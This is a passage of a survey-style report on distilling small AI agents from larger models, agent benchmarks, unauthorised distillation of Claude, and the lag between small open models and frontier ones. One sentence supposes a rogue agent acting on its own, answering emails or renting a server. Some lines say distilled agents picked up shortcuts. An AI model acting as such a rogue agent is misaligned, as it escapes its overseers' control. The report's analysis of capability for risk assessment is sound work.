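On-policy distillation gave better results in a tenth of the computing time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to how much information the model gets from each attempt. A reward for a correct answer is a single number, however long the answer is, while a teacher grades every token. The 1,800 hours can't include training the teachers, one of which has 235 billion parameters, but a company that already has a large model doesn't need to train it again.

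The report also concludes, on less evidence, that distillation widens the range of problems a student model can solve while reinforcement learning doesn't. The measure was the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. On AIME 2024, that share rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent with distillation and stayed at 90.0 with reinforcement learning. The test has 30 problems, so the gain was one problem, from 27 to 28. The AIME 2025 figure also rose by one problem.

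Grading every token equally works less well for long agent tasks. *ToolOPD* (2026) found that a few actions mostly decide whether a session succeeds. It has the teacher reread the student's session once the result is known, and gives more weight in training to actions where knowing the result changes the teacher's assessment. In *Keep Policy Gradient in Charge*, Ding, Xin and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) studied self-distillation, in which a copy of the student with extra information acts as the teacher. Some of the recipes they tried made the agent stop using its tools properly. They suspect that copying a teacher reinforces both useful habits and shortcuts, because the student never learns which led to success. Both papers therefore combine the teacher's grades with a reward for finishing the task.

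### Distilling agent sessions

In 2026 many groups trained small agents on recordings of larger ones at work. They used a program to generate command-line tasks with automatic checks, had a strong model attempt the tasks, filtered the recordings and trained the small agent on those that remained. The table shows the Terminal-Bench scores, in percent, from *Meta-Task* (2026), *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), *FACET* (2026) and *Terminal-Universe* (2026).

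| Source | Student | Sessions | Before | After | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Task* | Qwen3-32B | 3,221 | 4.1 | 31.8 | 2.0 |
| *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* | Qwen3-32B | 15,300 | 3.4 | 24.3 | 2.0 |
| The same | Qwen3-8B | 15,300 | 2.5 | 11.8 | 2.0 |
| *FACET* | Qwen3.5-4B | 1,200 | 17.6 | 24.7 | 2.1 |
| *FACET* | Qwen3.5-9B | 1,200 | 27.3 | 35.6 | 2.1 |
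| *FACET* | Qwen3.5-27B | 1,200 | 40.8 | 47.6 | 2.1 |
| *Terminal-Universe* | Qwen3.5-27B | 32,000 | 46.2 | 58.1 | 2.1 |

A small number of good sessions can be enough. *Meta-Task* used 3,221 sessions and scored higher than an earlier project, Nemotron-Terminal, which reached 27.4 percent with the same student and 490,500 sessions. The gains are smaller for newer students, which were already much better before the training. Qwen3.5-27B without any extra sessions beat every specially trained Qwen3-32B in the table, so the developer's own training matters more than the training others add afterwards.

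Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *FACET* and *Terminal-Universe* tested the same untrained model on the same version of the benchmark, but their scores differed by 5 points, which is most of *FACET*'s gain. *Terminal-Universe* also tested its student in Claude Code, a different harness from the one used in training. The student improved by 10.4 points there, almost as much as in the training harness.

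Training on more difficult tasks also helps. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026), a program repeatedly generated harder versions of tasks. Training on sessions from three rounds of these tasks raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on a difficult set of terminal tasks from 22.7 to 28.3 percent. A 122-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model rose from 20.0 to 30.0 percent.

A student may not need to see the teacher's reasoning. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) trained reasoning models on the teacher's actions, with the reasoning left blank, and penalized the student for drifting from its original behaviour so that it wouldn't forget how to reason. If this works as widely as the paper suggests, hiding a closed model's reasoning would only partly protect its agent skills from being copied.

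For agents, it is less clear that distillation beats reinforcement learning. *Tmax* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, used what it calls a simple reinforcement learning recipe, with a reward for completed tasks, to bring a 9-billion-parameter model to 33 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The distilled 9-billion-parameter model in the table scored close to that on a slightly different version of the test.

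### What transfers less well

Researchers noticed early that a student can sound like its teacher without being as capable. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the students' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but later automatic tests showed almost no progress on tasks that were rare in the training text. The students copied ChatGPT's confident style better than its accuracy. They were weak models trained on at most 150 million tokens, a small fraction of what DeepSeek used.

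The smaller models distilled from R1 learned to solve problems, but unevenly. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* tested R1 and the 32-billion-parameter distilled model on a wider range of tasks than DeepSeek had.

| Test | R1 | 32B student | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 94.3 | 97% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 92.9 | 88.2 | 95% |
| BFCL v3 (tool calls) | 56.9 | 53.5 | 94% |
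| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 91% |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 82.7 | 68.0 | 82% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 49.6 | 71% |
| Multi-IF (instructions over several turns, 8 languages) | 67.7 | 31.3 | 46% |

The 2025 AIME took place after DeepSeek had released the models, so neither could have seen its problems in training. R1 scored 10 points lower on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, and the student scored 23 points lower. Each test has only 30 problems, but the difference between these drops is large enough to suggest that the student relied more on familiar material than R1 did. DeepSeek's training samples were nearly all single questions with single answers, mainly in Chinese and English, which may explain the student's poor score on following instructions over several turns in many languages.

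The student model kept most of R1's ability to call tools, but R1 itself had little of that ability. Qwen3-14B, which is less than half the student's size, scored 70.4 on the same test after Alibaba distilled it in two phases from teachers other than R1.

Skills learned from agent sessions can be narrow too. *Terminal-Universe* tested two earlier session-trained versions of Qwen3-32B on EvoCode-Bench v2, where the agent must keep working on the same project as requirements accumulate. Both had scored around 30 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (28 and 31), but they got zero on the stricter measure of EvoCode-Bench v2. Qwen3-32B may also have scored zero before this training. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 6.3 to 20.1 on that measure after training on data that included sessions of several rounds.

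Training a student only on its teacher's successes leaves it weak at error recovery, because it rarely sees what to do after a bad mistake. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) therefore included failed sessions by its teacher, MiniMax M2.7, in a training set of 10,680 sessions, since they contain examples of diagnosing and repairing errors. The resulting 32-billion-parameter agent scored 29.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a good result for a Qwen3-32B student, but it is unclear from the score alone how much the failed sessions contributed.

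### How many facts fit in 27 billion parameters

A student model can't store all the information stored in a much larger teacher. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how much a model can store by training models on made-up biographies. Because they had generated the facts themselves, they could calculate how many bits of information each model had stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared around 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

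At 2 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model could hold up to 54 billion bits of facts, or 6.75 GB. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that 14 billion bits, the limit for a 7-billion-parameter model, would cover more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A trillion-parameter model could hold up to 37 times as much as the 27-billion-parameter one. Real models hold less because most facts are rare in their training data, and a small model is most likely to lack those rare facts. Distillation can influence which facts the student learns, but it can't raise the limit.

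Compression can lower this capacity. In the same experiments, storing weights in 8 bits did not reduce it, but a simple 4-bit method cut it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Better methods should lose less. Kim's 2-bit file of Qwen3.8-27B takes 6.8 GB, barely more than the facts alone would take up in a full model, so keeping all of them would leave almost no room for grammar, reasoning or tool use. Coding benchmarks might not reveal the loss of facts, since the agent can read most of what it needs in the project's files.

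Search tools make up for much of this when the missing fact is on a web page. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI, GPT-4o answered 38 percent correctly from memory. Jan-nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that Menlo Research released in 2025, scored 83 percent with a search tool. But these questions have short answers that someone has already written down. Search helps less when the agent fails to detect missing information, or when it lacks the background to judge the results. Search results also take up context. In Qwen3.8-27B, a 5,000-token web page adds about 0.33 GB to the cache.

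### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out how a student's quality depends on its teacher's. They measured quality by loss, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Their students learned to match the teacher's probabilities from the start of training, instead of improving a finished model as in the experiments above. The law they fitted is:

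L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it learns from, and L₀ is the loss it would have reached through ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. Everything after the first L_T represents how imperfectly the student imitates its teacher. This error shrinks as the student gets more parameters and more text.

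A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, because its predictions are harder to imitate. At first the student improves overall, but beyond a certain point the second effect is larger and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had put the best teacher at 2.5 times the student's size, or about 68 billion parameters for a 27-billion-parameter student. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss, so no fixed ratio holds in general.

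They also found that distillation beats ordinary training only when two conditions are met. The teacher must already exist or have other uses, and the student's training budget must stay below a threshold that grows with the student's size. With enough text, ordinary training always matches distillation. Companies that sell access to a large model meet the first condition, which helps explain why Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark.

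The law predicts loss on ordinary English text, so developers can't use it to determine which teacher would produce the best agent. The 32-billion-parameter student learned a great deal from R1, which was 21 times its size, but DeepSeek didn't report trying a weaker teacher. *CoT-Proxy* cites research by Li and colleagues in which small models learned poorly from the reasoning of strong ones, so the most capable closed model may not be the best teacher for a model that fits on a gaming card.

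### Distillation from closed models without permission

Training on text requires only the larger model's answers, so a company can distill a competitor's model through its paid service. Most developers of closed models forbid this. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls distillation in general a "widely used and legitimate training method", but accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

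Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, mostly about coding agents, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's alleged requests had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer without a teacher model's weights can approximate its grading this way. Anthropic also claims MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

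OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and said Chinese companies were reaching them through intermediaries. Computer Weekly adds that many people have accused the American developers of training on other people's data without permission.

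In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet and named its Qwen team, which makes Qwen3.8-27B. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts Alibaba's share at 151 million exchanges, but it summarizes another site's report of one company's claim. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* describes a US government advisory of 8 September that names six companies, and notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much Chinese AI depends on distillation.

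The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's letter when CNN published *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026). Alibaba did not reply to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Tian called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress and said that the whole industry uses distillation. In the quoted remarks, he defended the technique but did not address whether Alibaba used fraudulent accounts.

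DeepSeek has published one experiment relevant to the older suspicion that R1 learned to reason from OpenAI's models. The company applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model and so couldn't have learned from its output. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce some reasoning ability without training on a reasoning model's output, though the experiment doesn't show what was in R1's own training data.

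Anthropic's traffic records could show that someone made these requests, and perhaps who, but not what a company did with the answers. If an exchange is one request and one reply, an agent task with 150 tool calls takes about 150 exchanges. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would then amount to about 87,000 long sessions, Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million to about 23,000, and DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 to only 1,000. *Terminal-Universe* gained 12 points with 32,000 records, so MiniMax and Moonshot could plausibly have improved their agents in this way. DeepSeek's share looks too small to explain much of its models' general ability.

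No one has shown publicly that Claude's answers improved Qwen3.8-27B. The model needs the same memory and runs at the same speed either way, but the question would matter more for its successors. If much of the progress in small open models depends on closed ones, closed developers could slow it by cutting off access.

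## How small open models score on agent tasks beside frontier models

Qwen3.8-27B trails frontier models narrowly in one published comparison and widely in another. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Qwen's model card lists 73.0 percent for it and 78.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February 2026. On the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, Artificial Analysis gives it 20 points and Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model from September, 58. Only the first comparison suggests that a gaming graphics card can host an agent nearly as good as a recent frontier model.

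### What an agent has to do in each test

In Terminal-Bench, the agent gets a command line on an isolated computer and a job, such as compiling an old program or repairing a broken server. When it stops, automatic tests check the result, and the agent either passes or fails. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks in version 4.0 three times and reports the share of runs that pass. With so few tasks, scores vary by chance, and a score of 50% has a standard error of between 3.6 and 6.2 percentage points, depending on how often the three runs of each task agree.

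Qwen3.8-27B solved 39 percent of the tasks in Kim's trial of DeepSWE, which only requires code to pass a project's tests. FrontierCode 2.0 is stricter. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, it assesses whether a project's maintainers would accept the changes, based on their style and how little else they touch, as well as whether they work. Tests and an AI judge apply this standard to 132 tasks, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero.

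In computer-use tests, the agent works through a screen instead of a command line. In OSWorld, it receives screenshots and sends back mouse clicks and keystrokes, and a script then checks the resulting files and settings. In AutomationBench, the agent does office work without a screen, sending commands directly to simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce for at most 50 turns. Its score for each task is the share of objectives it met, or zero if it broke something it should have left alone, for example by deleting the wrong record.

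AA-Briefcase has longer office projects, with thousands of source files and up to 500 turns per task. AI judges check the finished documents against a list of criteria and compare them with other models' work. The result is an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess, which enters the index as:

share of points = (Elo − 500) / 2000

A rating of 1,000 earns a quarter of the points, so a score of 20 on the whole index doesn't mean that a model completes a fifth of the tasks.

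### How the harness, effort and time limit change a score

*Understanding AI Benchmarks* attributes a score to the combination of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring rules. Its author bets that small changes to each would reorder the top five on most benchmarks.

The same model can score differently in different tests. Uncompressed Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.6 percent in Kim's trial on 82 Terminal-Bench tasks, ten points below the figure in Qwen's model card. The choice of tasks, the time limit or other settings could explain the difference. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, when Artificial Analysis ran it, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists 68.1 percent. On Qwen's card, Qwen3.8-27B is 5.2 points behind Opus 4.6, or about four tasks in a set the size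 of Kim's. Differences between test set-ups could create or hide a gap that small.

A model can also raise its score by working longer. On GDPval-AA, another test of office work, Alibaba's large model Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. Its rating rose by 468 Elo points, enough to win about 94 percent of direct comparisons with the older model. It also used 15 times as many input tokens, which would badly slow a home machine without a working cache.

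Frontier models also score higher at higher effort settings. Opus 5.5 gains 23 points on the index between its lowest and highest settings, as IT之家 reports, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. If the highest setting gives 58 points, the lowest gives 35, which is still far above Qwen3.8-27B's best score. Commercial providers charge $3.53 per task for Qwen3.8-27B at the setting that produces that score. Someone who can use either model therefore gets better work for less money from Opus 5.5 at its lowest setting. The advantage of Qwen3.8-27B is that it can run on a machine its user controls.

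When a benchmark has a time limit, hardware speed can affect the score. García-Carrasco and colleagues set a two-hour limit, twice the usual one for their benchmark, because the shorter limit cut off slow models too often. On the four hardest of their ten tasks, uncompressed Qwen3.8-27B still ran out of time in 7 of 12 runs and succeeded in 4. The 8-bit version, which wrote 41.5 tokens a second instead of 23.3, succeeded in 8. Two of those successes took about 180,000 tokens each, more than the slower version could have written in two hours. A DGX Spark would need 2.3 to 3 hours to write that many tokens at the 17 to 22 tokens a second that its user measured.

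### Small models, large open models and the frontier

Artificial Analysis has rebuilt its index several times in 2026, and scores from different versions are not comparable. In April, Qwen3.5-27B scored 42 points and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, according to HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced two sets of agent tasks with harder ones. The newer Qwen3.6-27B later scored only 38 on version 4.1.1, according to the cloud company Qubrid.

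Version 5 came out on 27 October. Claude Fable 5.2 led it in November with 65 points (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). The table also uses scores from Artificial Analysis, Willison, Qubrid, IT之家, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* and Raschka (2026).

| Type of model | Version 4.1.1 (August 2026) | Version 5 (October and November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading closed model | Claude Opus 5: 63 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 |
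| Other closed models | Claude Opus 4.8: 57; GPT-5.6 Luna: 52 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; Claude Haiku 5.5: 36 |
| Large open models | Kimi K3: 60; Qwen3.8-Max: 58; GLM-5.2: 53; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 53 | GLM-5.3: 32; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 32; Mistral Large 4: 26 |
| Open models that fit in 32 GB | Qwen3.8-27B: 52; Qwen3.6-27B: 38 | Qwen3.8-27B: 20; Inkling 2 Mini: 20 |

In August, Qwen3.8-27B was 11 points behind the leader and one point behind GLM-5.2, a model 28 times its size. In a post Qubrid quotes, developers of the coding agent Cline called Qwen3.8-27B the first local model with frontier capability. Three months later, it was 45 points behind the leader.

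Qwen3.8-27B still scores close to some much larger open models. Mistral Large 4, with over a trillion parameters, is only six points ahead. Inkling 2 Mini may be the better choice for a laptop because it is faster than Qwen3.8-27B and Artificial Analysis gives both the same score.

By July, frontier models scored well above Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the version used in Qwen's model card. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* puts Opus 5 at 89 percent, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Among large open models, Raschka lists 82.7 percent for GLM-5.2 and 63.8 percent for Inkling, though Inkling's developer used its own harness. Qwen3.8-27B falls between them at 73.0 percent, failing about two and a half times as many tasks as Opus 5.

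### Why the same model has 52 points and then 20

Qwen3.8-27B scored 20 points on version 5.0.2, and Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the first release of version 5. These scores are roughly comparable because the two releases use nearly the same tests, apart from a newer edition of Terminal-Bench in 5.0.2. Opus 5.5 also scored 58 in September, but that was on version 4.3, so that score isn't comparable with Qwen3.8-27B's.

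Artificial Analysis produced both the 52 and the 20, so developers' interest in flattering results can't be the main reason for the conflict. Its August result even supports Qwen's card, putting the model only five points behind Opus 4.8, a later model than the one the card uses for comparison.

The tests changed much more. Only four of the nine in version 4.1.1 remain in version 5, all of them revised. Some of the old ones had become too easy for the best models. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, in September because it was saturated, meaning the top models had nearly reached the maximum score. A saturated test makes a weaker model look close to the frontier because the best models have little room to score higher.

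Version 5 also gives half its weight to coding and science, and most of the small model's deficit seems to lie there. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B* gives Qwen3.8-27B 36 points for finance and accounting, 39 for strategy and operations and 33 for legal work. The indexes for these fields leave out every coding and science test. If the model earns about 35 percent of the points in the half of the overall index that they draw on, it can average only about 5 percent in the other half:

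(35 + 5) / 2 = 20

The field indexes may weight their tests differently, so the true figure could be nearer 10 percent, which is still very low. Agent tasks account for four fifths of the weight in that half. The score of 20 therefore reflects a weakness at difficult technical work, and gaps in the model's general knowledge can't explain most of it. Mistral Large 4 has a milder form of the same weakness. By Raschka's calculation, it scores 40.6 in knowledge work and 31.7 in general questions, but 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science.

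The overall score can understate what a rogue agent could do, because an agent doesn't have to solve research problems in physics to answer emails or rent a server. For routine office work, the field scores are a better guide.

Tuning to the tests may explain part of the drop. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, or the questions may turn up in the training data by accident. Artificial Analysis now bases most of the index on private data, and IT之家 puts the share that rests on private tests or hidden answers at 60 percent. In the change from version 4.3 to version 5, the gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 to 12 points. IT之家 interprets this as the removal of points that models had gained by optimizing for public questions. (The open model in question was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46 points, whose weights the company had promised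 for early November.)

The individual results don't fit that explanation well. Kimi K3.1 Pro is furthest behind on HLE-Diamond, a public set of exam questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which also appears to be public. It scored 37 percent on the first, against 68 for Opus 5.5, and 34 percent on the second, against 63 for GPT-6 Astra. FrontierCode 2.0 came out at the same time as the new index, so developers had little chance to tune for it, yet the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent on it, ahead of Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7. For these large models, the difficulty of the tasks seems to matter more than whether developers could see them in advance. Qwen3.8-27B could be different, but no one has published its scores on matched public and private tasks.

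The two comparisons also use competing models of different ages. Qwen's card compares an August model with a frontier model that was already half a year old, and the version 5 ranking compares the same August model with models released from September to November. A small model can match an older frontier model on some tests and still be far behind the current one.

At least one comparison on the card is also unsound because it mixes results from a corrected set of tasks with an officially reported score. The benchmark is SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real projects, and OpenAI found about 30 percent of its tasks to be broken. If 30 of 100 tasks are broken and reject every correct solution, a model that solves 42 of the other 70 scores 42 percent on the full set and 60 percent on the sound tasks alone. The real effect is probably smaller, because some broken tasks still accept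 some solutions, but it could easily be larger than the score differences on the card.

### Failures on ten security tasks

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested small models in conditions close to a self-hosted agent's, with a simple open harness, a single graphics card and no internet. They ran twelve versions of Qwen models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, on ten known software flaws. The agents succeeded in 85 percent of runs on the six easier tasks and 19 percent on the four harder ones. Two of the easier tasks accept almost any file, even an empty one, and without them the success rate for that group is 81 percent.

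The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded in 14 of its 30 runs but never on a hard task. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 21 runs. On the two hardest tasks, whose known solutions are files of about 250,000 bytes, only the 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B succeeded, in three of six runs. The study included no frontier model. The ten tasks were chosen to include both flaws that frontier agents usually reproduce and flaws they rarely reproduce, so failing the hardest ones doesn't by itself distinguish a small model from a large one.

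Almost every run examined, including those that failed, identified the faulty function and the right idea. The agents mostly failed at turning the idea into a working file. One task required a file in a particular image format, and in 20 of 36 runs the agent initially got the first byte wrong. The program rejected these files before reaching the flaw, and the test server returned no explanation. The agent later corrected the byte in seven of those runs, three of which succeeded. The other 13 failed. One agent submitted 243 different files with the same wrong byte, repeating its reasoning almost word for word until its time ran out. Another made the same mistake 27 times, then inspected its file, found the error and succeeded on the next attempt.

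Some agents failed because they set no time limit on commands that could hang. In one task the agent could test its files on a local copy of the program, which sometimes never finished. The uncompressed Qwen3.8-27B usually set a time limit on the command and carried on. The 8-bit version set none, and in two of three runs it waited until the harness ended the run. Across all the models, 11 of the 17 runs that the harness stopped were stuck waiting like this. A harness that limited the time for every command could prevent such failures, so they reflect the whole agent more than the model.

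### How small errors add up over 150 steps

The compounding that makes slight damage from compression costly on long tasks applies to all the errors an agent makes. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task, its chance of finishing n steps is p^n. For the 150 steps of an average DeepSWE task:

0.99^150 ≈ 0.22 and 0.97^150 ≈ 0.01

An agent that gets 99 percent of its calls right would finish 22 percent of the tasks, and one that gets 97 percent right would finish 1 percent. By the same formula, Qwen3.8-27B's score of 39 percent on DeepSWE corresponds to getting 99.4 percent of calls right. A model would need to get about 99.8 percent right to solve 70 percent of the tasks.

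The formula is too pessimistic because agents recover from many of their errors. A failed command usually returns a message, and the agent can try something else. If it recovers from a share r of its errors, its chance of finishing is:

(1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r))^n

The table applies this to 150 steps. In the vulnerability study, agents whose first file failed later succeeded in 31 percent of runs. In the trials by Jang and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B recovered in 55 percent of cases after a failed tool call. The 90 percent row is hypothetical. Neither study measured recovery from a single wrong step on a task like DeepSWE, so the table only illustrates how strongly the result depends on r.

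| Share of errors the agent recovers from | 99% right per step | 97% right per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 1% |
| 31% | 35% | 4% |
| 55% | 51% | 13% |
| 90% | 86% | 64% |

If neither agent recovers from its errors, the more reliable one finishes more than 20 times as many tasks as the other. If both recover from 90 percent of their errors, the more reliable one finishes only about a third more. Two models that make the same number of mistakes can therefore perform very differently on long tasks if one is better at noticing its mistakes.

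Taking more steps doesn't always make an agent more likely to fail, because some steps are checks that can correct earlier errors. Qwen3.8-Max took more than four times as many steps as its predecessor on GDPval-AA and did much better.

The formula wrongly assumes that errors are independent. In the vulnerability study, 49 percent of the runs that submitted anything succeeded with the first file. After a first failure, the second file worked in 15 percent of cases, and each later file in only about 3 percent. This drop is partly because the easy tasks are already solved by then, but the agent that submitted 243 wrong files shows that a model can also get stuck on its own mistake. In that task, 16 of the 36 runs began with the correct byte, and 12 of those succeeded. Stopping a stuck agent and starting again with an empty context would often work better than letting it continue. The new attempt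 needs no extra memory, so even a small machine can run it if the task has no deadline.

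## How many months separate frontier models from those that fit on one graphics card

Researchers can measure the distance between a small model and the frontier in months as well as in points. The number of months gives a rough idea of when people will be able to run today's frontier abilities at home. The method is to pick a score on a test and find two dates:

lag = date a model of limited size first reached the score − date a frontier model first reached it

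On GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent in December 2024. The first model to reach 74 percent and fit on a gaming card was LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B in July 2025, a lag of 7.3 months. At 62 percent, the lag was 4.3 months, from OpenAI's o1-mini to a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. At 47 percent, it was 6.6 months. Because the lag varies with the score, a single pair of models is weak evidence, and researchers average over many pairs.

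### Epoch AI's study of gaming cards

These dates come from the most detailed study of the question, *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), by Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. They plotted models' scores by release date, then drew one straight line through the best frontier models and another through the best small open models. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

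| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score that includes the first two tests | 6.3 months |

Somala and Emberson put the lag between frontier models and those that fit on one graphics card at 6 to 12 months. To find the largest model that fits on a card, they added up the memory needed for the weights (0.54 bytes, or about 4.3 bits, per parameter), a cache of 8,000 tokens (6.6 GiB) and everything else (2 GiB). This gave a limit of about 28 billion parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090.

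The limit of 28 billion parameters is about right for agents built on newer models, even though agents need far more than the 8,000 tokens of context it allows for. Somala and Emberson note that a reasoning model writing 20,000 tokens would need 15 GiB of cache, leaving room for fewer than 11 billion parameters on the RTX 4090. But they assumed a design that uses a lot of cache per token. In Qwen3.8-27B, 6.6 GiB holds about 108,000 tokens, more than the median context on DeepSWE.

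The tests are a bigger problem for anyone interested in agents, because GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and LM Arena measure answers to questions, not long series of tool calls. The scores also probably come mostly from uncompressed models, while the size limit assumes 4-bit weights, so the estimated lag leaves out any performance lost to compression.

Somala and Emberson warn that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, which would make the real lag somewhat longer. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 Medium is a possible example from their data. In April 2024, it scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, ahead of the 31 percent GPT-4 had scored ten months earlier. On LM Arena, however, a version of Phi-3 Medium with a shorter context window was 74 Elo points behind GPT-4, which means users would prefer GPT-4's answer about 60 percent of the time.

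### What has happened since August 2025

The study's data end in August 2025, and Epoch AI doesn't seem to have repeated it. *Open-weight models*, Epoch's list of its work on the subject, runs to 29 October 2026 and includes no newer study of gaming cards.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough estimate of the lag. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in February 2026, scores 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, with 147.3. The lag is therefore about ten months for a model that would fit on a 32 GB card, although the margin of error on the Qwen model's score runs from 141 to 151.

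The second estimate uses the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched the open GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. In August, Qwen3.8-27B scored one point less than GLM-5.2, so it was at least five months behind the closed models. The lag might well be longer on the later version of the index, where the small model did much worse.

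Both estimates are compatible with the old range of 6 to 12 months, but they rest on one model each.

### Open models of any size

More recent studies mostly compare frontier models with the best open models of any size. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI identified the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

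This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the simulated reruns that Epoch uses to estimate uncertainty. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. The ten-month lag for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is based on this stricter rule, so having to fit on a gaming card seems to have added about four months.

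Edwards and Emberson think they may be understating the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, criticizes the index's coding tests for using a simple loop with a fixed token budget, while developers train their models to work in harnesses such as Claude Code. This mismatch could make the estimated lag too long or too short.

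The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

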